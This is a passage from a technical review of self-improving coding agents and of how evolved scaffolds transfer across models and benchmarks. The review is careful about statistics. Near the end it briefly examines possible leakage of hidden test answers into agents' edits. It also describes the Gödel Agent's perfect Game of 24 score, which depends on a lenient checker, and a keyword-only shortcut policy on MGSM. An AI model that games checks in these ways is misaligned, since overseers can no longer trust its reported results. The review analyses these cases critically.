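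In the real runs, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine used the same open model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), the same starting agent, 200 tests and 24 modifications each, and took about the same time. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with Huxley and to 78.3% with Mendel. Mendel's three-task lead is well within the margin of error. Its lead on Polyglot was much larger. The table also shows the results when Liu and colleagues removed each kind of comparison. The task counts assume 59 tasks, which fits the percentages.

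| Version | Polyglot score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 30 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9% | 46 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 55 |
| Without comparisons across tasks | 79.7% | 47 |
| Without comparisons across lineages | 74.6% | 44 |

The nine-task lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is about 2.4 standard errors, and Liu and colleagues report that a test on the full benchmark confirmed it. Picking a lucky winner is also less of a problem than usual, because agents took only about eight tests each on average during the search, so most of the winner's final score probably comes from tasks that were not used to choose it.

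The results of removing one kind of comparison are harder to explain. If each kind helped by itself, a version with only one should score between the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the full system. But one such version solved only one more task than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and the other solved two fewer. The comparisons may help only in combination, though there is no obvious reason why they should. Or the full system may have had a lucky run, which is quite possible in a search with only 24 modifications. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. Five runs each of the full system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more informative than more removal experiments.

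### Two parents and a shared pool

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets lineages share experience in every round. The system picks two parents and pools their records. Each record contains the parent's past code changes and, for a task it failed, its attempt, the log and the test result. OpenAI's o1 reads the whole pool and suggests changes for each parent. Each parent then edits its own code to produce one child.

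The rule for picking parents rewards agents that solve unusual tasks:

selection score = benchmark score × √novelty

Novelty is an agent's average distance from the four agents most like it. If two agents each solve five tasks and share four of them, their similarity is 4/5 and their distance is 0.2. An agent with a benchmark score of 50% and a novelty of 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.22, while one with a benchmark score of 40% and a novelty of 0.4 gets 0.25, so the weaker agent ranks higher. The two top-ranked agents become the parents.

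The best agent scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% at the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the agents and solved the tasks for the first 20 rounds, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over for the last 10, so an unknown part of the 51-point rise comes from the better model. Weng and colleagues also compare the result with the 71.8% scored by OpenHands with GPT-5, but this is weak evidence about the scaffolds because the models differ.

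Their comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine is fairer. They ran their version of it for 60 rounds with one child each, which produces as many children as 30 rounds with two each, and they switched models at the same point. A run on SWE-bench cost about the same for both systems, and their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7%.

The two headline scores probably come from different task sets, however. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so 71.0% fits 355 solved tasks, but 56.7% doesn't fit any whole number. It does fit 34 of 60, and 60 is the number of tasks in the two earlier stages of testing. Even so, the new system's third-best agent scored 63.3%, or 38 of 60, which is higher than the other system's best. On Polyglot, the final scores of 88.3% and 68.3% fit 53 and 41 of 60 tasks, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors.

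Weng and colleagues also traced nine useful tools through both runs. The new system's best agent had eight of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five, and the other four had appeared in branches it did not descend from, which is direct evidence of the waste that sharing is supposed to prevent. They also point out that their best agent had 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but a system that uses two parents per child will produce more ancestors whether or not they contribute anything.

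In a separate test, repairing a bug planted in an agent took an average of 1.4 rounds when the group included a bug-free agent, compared with 5 for an agent working alone, so the model evidently uses the pool.

The 20-percentage-point gain on Polyglot could come from the new rule for picking parents as well as from sharing experience, because the comparison changed both. Sharing is also less new than it may seem, since the Self-Improving Coding Agent could already read its whole archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine is easy to beat at sharing because it uses only one log per edit.

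### When the improvement procedure can change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 chooses what to change. Zhang and colleagues' *Hyperagents* moves that choice into the code that agents can edit. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies agents. The modifying part starts with a one-line instruction to change anything in the codebase, and it has access to earlier test results and the number of rounds left. It has to develop any better procedure itself. In some runs, it added a record of scores and a memory file with notes on what had worked. It cannot change the model, the tasks or the scoring.

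On Polyglot, with the same models, tasks and number of rounds, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the extra freedom brought no visible gain in coding. It mattered more on paper decisions and robot rewards, where the Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero with its coding prompt. After the researchers rewrote the prompt for these tasks, it reached 0.590 on paper decisions and 0.348 on robot rewards. Hyperagents reached 0.710 and 0.372 without that help, though neither lead over the customised version was statistically significant. The editable procedure therefore replaced some human work. The budgets match only in rounds, because an agent can make any number of model calls within a time limit.

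This is the only one of the four projects that measured skill at improving agents separately from skill at tasks. CMP mixes the two, since a good child may owe its score to its parent's editing or to the code it inherited. Zhang and colleagues instead froze the modifying part, let it produce 50 new agents, and recorded how far the best one improved on the agent it started from. They used a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and took hyperagents from the earlier runs on papers and robots. Then they swapped the two parts separately:

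| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median gain | Lowest and highest of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Modifying part only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The modifying part accounts for nearly all the gain, and its worst run beat the best run with neither part. So these agents became better at improving other agents, on a task they had not practised.

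The size of the advantage is less clear, because the starting agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format. A modifier that reliably fixed the format would get a large gain even if it could not improve agents in any other way. The full system, which keeps changing its modifier, also overcame the problem from scratch and reached 0.61 after 200 rounds. When it started from the earlier hyperagents, it improved faster at first and reached 0.64, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant.

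A test without the format problem produced a smaller gain. Zhang and colleagues combined a modifier from the earlier runs with an existing hand-written grader and ran the system for 200 rounds. Accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. They did not repeat the test with an untrained modifier, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the learned skill. They report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds, and they do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

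### What random parents reveal about the archive

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the rule for choosing parents matters. They ran hyperagents five times with each of three rules and averaged the test scores for paper decisions and robot rewards. The starting agent scored 0.030.

| How the system chose parents | Median score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the archive | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
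| By a rule that the agents could rewrite | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| By the usual hand-written rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The agents that could rewrite the rule for choosing parents started with random choice and soon replaced it. In every run, they came up with a version of a known method that adds a bonus for agents with few children. But the differences between the three rules were not statistically significant, and random choice achieved about 80% of the gain.

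Random choice keeps the archive but drops selection by score, while the latest-only version drops both, so comparing them helps separate the two effects. In *Hyperagents*, the latest-only version's median scores on the two tasks average about 0.06, and the version with random choice did far better. Keeping old agents therefore seems to matter much more than choosing cleverly among them, at least on these tasks, where getting past the format problem made a big difference.

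The Huxley-Gödel Machine's two-task lead is consistent with this. Its rule for choosing parents is a reasonable replacement for the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the scores do not show that it is better. For coding, the evidence for keeping an archive still comes mainly from the Darwin Gödel Machine's own experiments, because all four later systems kept an archive and none tried coding without one. The results from shared logs are evidence against the original design's separation between lineages. An archive's record of what other agents tried may be as valuable as its supply of parents.

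## Tests of evolved scaffolds on other models, benchmarks and languages

A search that improves a scaffold for one model may produce tools that help any model, or workarounds for problems specific to that model. Researchers cannot tell which from the score on the original benchmark, so they freeze the scaffold and run it with a model or on tasks not used in the search.

The starting agent has to go through the same swap. If S(h, m, b) is the score of scaffold h with model m on benchmark b, the transferred gain is

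gain(m, b) = S(evolved, m, b) − S(starting, m, b)

Subtracting the starting agent's score with the new model keeps a stronger model's own ability from counting as transfer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scaffold, for example, scored 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the extra 9.5 points may only reflect the better model. The starting agent scored 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the transferred gain is 40.5 points. In other transfer tests, the same system's scaffolds gained as little as 1 point.

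### Six swaps of the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each of their two main runs. One agent's scaffold had evolved on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the tasks, and the other's on Polyglot, where o3-mini did. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by its standard error. The standard errors assume that the scores are independent and come from 200 SWE-bench tasks or all 225 Polyglot exercises.

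| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved scaffold | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 3.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 0.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 0.3 |
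| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 1.1 |

The two swaps between benchmarks probably used the usual model for each benchmark, since the starting scores match that model's scores. If so, they changed the model as well as the tasks.

The SWE-bench scaffold improved scores in all three tests. It raised o3-mini's score by 10 points, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

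The Polyglot scaffold raised each Claude model's score by only about three exercises out of 225, or 1.3 points. Those results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 10, so the scaffold may still have helped Claude. The same scaffold had raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points. The difference between the two gains is about 2.6 standard errors, which suggests that most of the benefit disappeared with Claude.

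Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of model swaps that the improvements generalise beyond the model used in the run. The SWE-bench results support this conclusion, but the Polyglot results are evidence against it.

One reason may be that the 80 iterations of search fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. With the starting agent, Claude solved 32.0% of Polyglot, slightly more than o3-mini solved with the evolved scaffold.

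The model swaps on SWE-bench also reused the 200 tasks that had guided the search. Rerunning the winning scaffold with a new model removes the effect of luck on its original score, but it would not expose edits that happen to suit those tasks. The swaps between benchmarks avoid that problem.

### What held Claude 3.7 Sonnet back

Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the state of the art on SWE-bench Verified, but in the starting agent it scored slightly lower than its predecessor and 4 points lower than o3-mini. The starting agent's scaffold was probably limiting its score.

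Scores from human-written scaffolds support this. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected leaderboard results for the same model in different scaffolds. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has only a shell and a basic loop, and the SWE-bench team uses it to compare models. The table lists these results alongside those of the two agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks |
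|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, starting agent | 19.0% | 200 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 500 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, evolved scaffold | 59.5% | 200 |
| SWE-agent | 62.4% | 500 |
| Leaderboard entry named "Tools" | 63.2% | 500 |
| OpenHands | 66.4% | 500 |

With only a shell and a loop, mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8%, so about 34 points of the 40.5-point gain could have come from replacing the starting agent with almost any working scaffold. The task sets differ, but this probably has little effect on the comparison, because OpenHands with the older Claude model had scored about the same on the 200 tasks as on the full benchmark. The evolved scaffold leads mini-SWE-agent by 6.7 points, or about 1.6 standard errors.

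The starting agent also had a shell, so in principle the model could have worked exactly as it did in mini-SWE-agent. Something else in the setup must have hindered it. The editor that overwrote whole files and the strict time limit are obvious possible causes, but Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

Switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 13.4 points in OpenHands and 9.5 points in the evolved scaffold, but nothing in the starting agent. Self-modification had removed an obstacle that kept the starting agent from benefiting from the newer model, which is useful even if people already knew how to avoid that obstacle.

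### From bug fixes to exercises, and from Python to other languages

The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which is the best evidence that the search found something general. The search had used only Python repositories, yet the scaffold solved 65 exercises, just four fewer than the one evolved on Polyglot itself.

In the other direction, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 24.5%. That is only nine more tasks out of 200, or about one standard error, so the gain could be luck, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gains across benchmarks as consistent. It is also far below the 30-point gain from searching on SWE-bench itself.

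The difference in tasks could explain the asymmetry. An agent that can repair a large repository can also write a single new file, but a scaffold evolved on single-file tasks may gain little that helps with repositories. The change of model could also explain it, because the Polyglot scaffold evolved with o3-mini and all its weak results came from tests with Claude. Running that scaffold on SWE-bench with o3-mini would help separate the two explanations, and the starting agent's score of 23.0% in that setup provides a baseline.

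Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that used only Polyglot's Python exercises, then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did slightly better on Python than the agent from the all-language search and somewhat worse on the other languages, but it still clearly beat the starting agent and Aider on those languages.

Transfer between languages is easier than transfer between models or benchmarks, because the exercises keep the same format. The model can already write C++, so the scaffold only has to help with steps that every language shares, such as reading the instructions, writing the file and checking the result. A search on Python exercises can improve the scaffold on all of these steps.

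### GPT-5 in a scaffold evolved with GPT-5 mini

Wang and colleagues tested a scaffold evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to modify based on their descendants' results, on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original SWE-bench. The scaffold had evolved on SWE-bench Verified, which shares 93 of these tasks, so the other 207 were new to it. The comparison included SWE-agent, a human-written agent that held the top officially checked result on the benchmark.

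| Agent | Model | 207 new tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| Evolved scaffold | GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Evolved scaffold | GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

With the original model, GPT-5 mini, the evolved scaffold solved 83 of the new tasks and the starting agent solved 72, a gain of only 1.1 standard errors. Based on the percentages, the evolved scaffold also solved four more of the 93 tasks it could have practised on than the starting agent did. That is a gain of about 4 points, compared with 5 on the new tasks, so the scaffold shows no sign of having merely adapted to its practice tasks, although the numbers are too small to rule this out.

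Switching the evolved agent to GPT-5 raised its score on new tasks from 40.1% to 48.8%. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the evolved design transfers robustly to other models. But they did not run the starting agent with GPT-5, so the transferred gain cannot be calculated. The stronger model could account for the whole rise, and the starting agent might have gained as much or more.

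The comparison with the top leaderboard entry has a similar problem, because the models differ as well as the scaffolds. The evolved scaffold with GPT-5 solved one more new task than SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. In a fairer comparison, with both scaffolds using GPT-5 mini, the evolved scaffold also solved one more new task. It had reached the level of a good human design, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

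Wang and colleagues also tested the evolved scaffold on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent GitHub issues. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it solved 27.0% of the Lite version, ahead of the previous best leaderboard score of 24.7%. Contamination is less likely with recent issues, but this test again lacks a score for the starting agent.

### Larger gains on the new model than on the old one

The Mendel Gödel Machine compares logs from several runs before each edit, and its model-swap tests include the proper baseline. Liu and colleagues took the SWE-bench scaffolds from their runs of this system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine and tested them on the same 60 tasks, replacing Qwen with two DeepSeek models.

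| Model | Starting agent | Huxley scaffold | Mendel scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

Both scaffolds helped both new models. The gains with V4-Pro, 25 and 30 points, are about 3 and 3.5 standard errors from zero. The gains with V4-Flash are less certain, at about 1 and 2 standard errors. The two scaffolds differ by only three or four tasks on either DeepSeek model, so the table gives little reason to prefer one search method over the other.

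V4-Pro gained three to five times as much as the model that guided the search. This resembles the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result, because V4-Pro is the stronger DeepSeek model but had the lowest starting score. *Beyond the Model* also tested V4-Pro on 300 issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 34.3% in OpenCode, a much more elaborate coding product. The model evidently does not need an elaborate scaffold to fix bugs, so its 45% starting score probably reflects a poor match with this starting agent.

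Liu and colleagues also took scaffolds evolved on Polyglot and tested them, with the same Qwen model, on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers repositories in several programming languages. The reported percentages are consistent with 60 tasks on each benchmark.

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual | Tasks solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 16.7% | 41.7% | 35 of 120 |
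| Huxley, evolved on Polyglot | 13.3% | 43.3% | 34 of 120 |
| Mendel, evolved on Polyglot | 26.7% | 55.0% | 49 of 120 |

The Huxley scaffold had gained 16 tasks on Polyglot but lost one in total here. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scaffold, it helped little or not at all with repository work. The model stayed the same this time, which supports the explanation that the change in tasks caused the weak results. The Mendel scaffold did better, with a combined gain of about 1.9 standard errors. This suggests that comparing logs can produce more general edits, but the evidence is one scaffold from one run.

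Liu and colleagues' highest transfer score was 96.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which the Mendel scaffold reached with V4-Pro. The same scaffold had reached 93.3% with Qwen. As with GPT-5, they do not report the starting agent's score with V4-Pro, so it is unclear how much of the 96.9% came from the scaffold.

### Does each model need its own scaffold?

Transfer would be simple if a scaffold added the same number of points to every model. Whether it does is easier to study with human-written scaffolds, because researchers can test many of them with many models. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 office, data and software tasks, with partial credit for incomplete work. They measured how well a model m and a scaffold h fit together as

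fit(m, h) = score(m, h) − average for m − average for h + overall average

A fit of zero means the pair scored as expected, given how good the model and the scaffold are separately. A large negative fit means the two work badly together.

For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in a scaffold called Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Goose gave GPT-5.6 Terra its highest score, but Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose did not have. Other models used the shell to read files. A search that used only those models would have gained little by adding the tool.

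Six of the seven scaffolds came first with at least one model, but Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and scaffold only once, and many of the leads are small enough to be luck. They also tried choosing a separate scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, instead of a single scaffold for all. This changed the average score on held-out tasks by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Avoiding a bad match therefore matters much more than finding the ideal one, at least among mature scaffolds. This fits the transfer results, where the largest gains came from replacing a starting agent that suited the new model badly.

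*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found small differences in scores between scaffolds. It tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 between 38% and 46%. The 95% interval for even the 8-point gap reaches zero. With 50 tasks, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 5 or 10 points.

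With both models, OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. An evolved scaffold's weaknesses may therefore transfer to a new model along with its strengths.

Vats and Golev report a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between Goose and OpenCode, but most of it may come from how the tokens were counted. Their figures work out to about 750 tokens per turn for Goose with Qwen, which is implausibly few for an agent that normally resends its growing history to the model each turn. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose. Vats and Golev list differences in token counting as a possible contributor.

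### Frontier models can still disagree about scaffolds

Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). If this held generally, evolved scaffolds would matter less as models improved. The pattern is less clear on harder tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows results for two of the models in two of the scaffolds.

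| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Claude led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points with OpenHands but trailed it by 30 with PI, a shift of about three standard errors. Switching from OpenHands to PI improved GPT-6 Astra's score but lowered Claude's by 27 points.

One possible cause, based on the logs, is that PI, a lean scaffold, has no default time limit in its shell, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. This happened in 34 runs across two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra largely avoids the problem because it sets its own limit on most commands. A self-editing agent built on such a model would rarely see this failure in its logs, so the fault could stay in its scaffold until another model exposed it.

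The best scaffold also varied by benchmark for four of the five models. The fifth, Kimi K3, did best in the openJiuwen framework on all three benchmarks. On game-programming tasks, however, *GameLogicBench* (2026) found that Claude Code had the highest solve rate with every model in its scaffold comparison. A scaffold that leads across models on one kind of work may therefore not lead on another.

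How well an evolved scaffold works with later models also seems to depend on the task. *Beyond the Model* reports that the advantage of OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But on ProgramBench, where an agent has to build a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, perhaps because weaker models could not make good use of the extra tools. A scaffold evolved for bug fixing may therefore become less useful as models improve, while one evolved for building whole programs could become more useful. The transfer tests of evolved scaffolds described here cover only bug fixes and short exercises.

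## What the rewritten code contains

The code that the three systems wrote for themselves is mostly familiar engineering. Six edits separate the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent from its starting agent, and human-built agents already had close equivalents of most of them. Zhang and colleagues printed the edits in full but did not test the finished agent with single edits removed, so the paper doesn't show how much each one contributed.

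### Six edits to the starting agent

| Edit | New behaviour | Starting agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects a fix that is empty or changes only test files, and tries again, up to three attempts in total | Submitted whatever it had |
| 2 | Can view a chosen range of lines | Its editor showed the whole file |
| 3 | Replaces an exact piece of text | Its editor overwrote the whole file |
| 4 | Summarises older messages when the conversation no longer fits in the context window | Stopped with an error |
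| 5 | Writes up to three fixes, runs the project's existing tests on each and picks one | Made one attempt |
| 6 | Shows each new attempt the earlier fixes and their test results | Had no earlier attempts to show |

The third edit produced agent 24, which scored 40.5%. If the paper lists the edits in the order the agents made them, the score rose by about 20 points over the first three edits and by the other 9.5 points, about two standard errors, over the last three.

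### Changing one line of a long file

Suppose a 400-line file contains these two functions, and the first one has a bug:

```
def area(w, h):
    return w + h

def perimeter(w, h):
    return 2 * (w + h)
```

To fix `area` with the starting agent's editor, the model has to write out the entire file to change one character. At ten tokens a line, that takes 4,000 tokens. With string replacement, the model writes only the old line and the new one, which takes fewer than 50 tokens.

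Copying also introduces errors. If the model miscopies one line in a thousand, about a third of its 400-line overwrites will contain at least one miscopied line (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33).

The rule that the old text must occur exactly once also prevents edits to code the model didn't mean to change. If the model tries to replace `w + h` with `w * h`, the tool finds two matches, changes nothing and returns an error with the count. The model can then supply `return w + h`, which occurs only once. Agent 6's tool, which replaces every match, would have fixed `area` but broken `perimeter`.

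Agent 6 wrote about 165 lines of new tests for its editing tool, compared with 65 for agent 24's. Agent 6's tests checked whether the tool worked as intended, not whether it would help a model fix bugs.

The second and third edits produced an editor that made it easier and safer to view and edit part of a file, but the starting agent could already do both through its shell. The shell tool's description includes a command for showing lines 10 to 25 of a file.

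### Retrying and choosing among fixes

The first edit treats a file as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. Astropy keeps its tests inside its packages, so a fix that changed only the test file `astropy/table/tests/test_table.py` would pass the check. The first 60 benchmark tasks all came from Django and Sphinx, so the search had little chance to reveal this problem.

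The fifth edit, which looks like the most ambitious, connected parts that were mostly in the starting code already. That code had functions for running the project's tests, scoring the results, and choosing among fixes (`score_tie_breaker`), but the starting agent's main procedure used none of them. The fifth edit connected them in a loop, and the sixth improved the loop by using the test score first and the tie-breaker only for ties.

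The limit of three attempts from the first edit still applies, so one rejected fix leaves at most two candidates. The agent can't run the benchmark's hidden tests, and a fix that passes every existing test may still be wrong.

When a conversation is too long, the fourth edit summarises it by sending the text of everything except the last two messages to the same model, but that request can itself be too long. If the request fails, the code keeps only the first message and the last two.

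### The same ideas on Polyglot, and a step backwards

The best Polyglot agent came from a separate run and has four edits, which largely overlap with those from the other run. One lets the agent make up to three attempts and gives it the earlier test results. Another adds partial viewing, string replacement, line insertion and an undo command to the editor. Since both runs began with nearly the same tools, the overlap suggests that whole-file editing and single attempts limited the starting agents.

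A third edit made the editor slightly worse. The editor originally inserted new text before the chosen line, and the edit made it insert after that line instead. The tool still rejects line 0, so it can no longer insert anything above the first line of a file. The change remained in the winning lineage, presumably because it did little harm. A change can therefore survive in a winning agent without having improved it.

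The fourth edit extracts more detail from test results. It has separate rules for Python, JavaScript and Rust, and for other languages it counts words in the output. It counts every "ok" as a pass and every "not ok" as a failure, so a line containing "not ok" counts as both.

### Diffs and a syntax tree

Robeyns and colleagues report that the Self-Improving Coding Agent at first edited files by overwriting them whole, but soon wrote editing tools it called "smart", which accept a range of lines or a diff (a list of lines to remove and add). Its file-editing score rose from 82% to 92% in the first two rounds, while its SWE-bench score was still 17%.

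At version 9, the agent added a tool for finding where a program defines a given name. A plain text search for a function called `area` returns its definition, but also every call to it, every comment that mentions it, and words such as `textarea`. The new tool can return only the definition because it uses a syntax tree, a representation of the code that labels each part as a definition, a call or something else.

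On the benchmark for finding names, versions 0 to 8 averaged 32% and later versions averaged 39%. Some of the target names were in external libraries that weren't installed, which kept all the scores low. On SWE-bench, version 9 scored 47%, compared with 37% for version 6, its probable parent. With 50 tasks, that gap is only about one standard error.

Robeyns and colleagues suggest that the tool may have relied on their benchmarks being mostly in Python. Each language needs its own parser to produce a syntax tree, so a tool built for Python would not help with a C++ project.

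In the separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent added a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and routines for checking answers, but the run brought little improvement.

### A search program in place of the model

The Gödel Agent made the most drastic rewrite. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing four numbers, using each number once. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.

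Yin and colleagues started the agent with a function that prompts a language model for a solution. In one run, the agent failed six times to improve this function, then replaced it with a search program and reached 100% accuracy.

The program picks two numbers, combines them with one operation and puts the result back with the others. It repeats this until one number is left. If that number isn't 24, it goes back and tries another combination. There are 12 ways to pick an ordered pair from four numbers and four operations to apply, which gives 48 possible first steps. The second step has 24 possibilities and the third has 8:

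48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216

A computer can try 9,216 sequences almost instantly. (The published program also tries every ordering of the four numbers, which repeats the same work up to 24 times.)

This was a sensible solution, and an agent that could only rewrite prompts could not have found it. But the finished program never calls the language model, so the 100% result shows that the model making the edits could write a standard search algorithm and that the agent was free to use it. It does not measure how much a scaffold can help a model reason.

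The published code also returns a list of steps followed by 24.0, instead of the single expression the original prompt asked for. The perfect score therefore depends on a checker that accepts such a list, and the paper doesn't describe the checker.

The same approach was much less suited to school mathematics. In one MGSM run, the agent's sixth version also stopped calling a model. It added the numbers if the problem contained "sum" or "total", subtracted if it found "difference" or "less", and returned 0 if it found no keyword. MGSM has problems in several languages, so English keywords could not have been much help. By the 14th version, the agent was calling a model again.

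Like the final MGSM policy, the best policies for the other three question benchmarks rely on a vote among several answers. Some of the details look careless. The MMLU policy shows the model worked examples, one of which is placeholder text with the question "Lorem Ipsum?" and the answer A. The GPQA policy, which Yin and colleagues describe as highly diverse, requests five answers at temperature 0. This makes the answers nearly identical, so the vote can change very little.

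### How many of the edits were new?

None of the six SWE-bench edits introduces a new technique. Anthropic's two-tool agent already had partial viewing and exact string replacement, SWE-agent shortened old tool outputs to save space, and the Stanford lab's scaffold selected among candidate fixes. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024) had built SWE-Search, a coding agent that can backtrack and explore alternatives using Monte Carlo tree search, which gives more attempts to branches that have gone well. Self-Refine, one of the hand-designed methods in Yin and colleagues' comparison, already showed a model its earlier attempt so that it could improve on it. The exact check for test-only fixes may be new, but it is a small filter.

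The editor in the best Polyglot agent uses the same five command names as Anthropic's editor tool: `view`, `create`, `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, and Anthropic had designed its tool for that model, so the model was probably reproducing that tool.

Several sentences in the starting agent's tool descriptions also match Anthropic's word for word, so its editor looks like Anthropic's editor with partial viewing, string replacement, insertion and undo removed. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the starting agent simple so that self-improvement would be easy to see.

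That is a fair way to test whether a system can find useful tools without a person choosing them. The agents had to write working code, and the search had to distinguish agent 24's good editor from agent 6's poor one. But the 30-point gain depends heavily on which tools the designers left out of the starting agent. Leaving out one more could have made the gain larger without making the final agent better.

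Yin and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point in the Game of 24 by giving the Gödel Agent several initial policies, including a prompt designed to produce answers in the wrong format. Weaker starting policies led to larger gains, but even these didn't take the agent past Tree of Thoughts, a human-designed method in which a model explores several partial solutions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's long run fits this pattern, since it started at 53.2% on SWE-bench Verified and gained only 8 points.

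Sakana AI calls the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements fundamental and broadly transferable. "Fundamental" is fair if it means that almost any coding agent needs these improvements, but engineers had already built them for that reason. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to get their agent to propose truly novel ideas. Yin and colleagues say that current models struggle to innovate beyond the best existing algorithms.

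A better test of invention would start the Darwin Gödel Machine from Anthropic's agent, which scored 49% on the full benchmark with a single attempt per task. The self-edited agent needed up to three attempts per task to reach 50% on its 200 tasks. If the search raised Anthropic's agent well above 49%, the improvement could not come from restoring missing tools.

### Hidden tests in the diagnosis

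The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits could in principle also contain leaked test answers. The coding agents never saw the hidden tests while solving tasks, but o1 saw them when diagnosing failures. If o1 had put an answer into its feature request, the child agent might have attempted the same task with that answer in its code.

Zhang and colleagues respond that they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised or hard-coded solutions. They add that the improvements often carried over to other models and tasks. They had also instructed o1, in its prompt, not to propose anything specific to one issue or repository.

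The inspection is convincing for the winning agent, and readers can repeat it. The six edits contain no expected answers and don't name any benchmark project. Each edit started from at most one failed task, so the winner's lineage could have drawn on the hidden tests of at most six tasks. Even if every edit had planted the answer to its own task, the score on 200 tasks would have risen by only 3 percentage points, a tenth of the actual gain.

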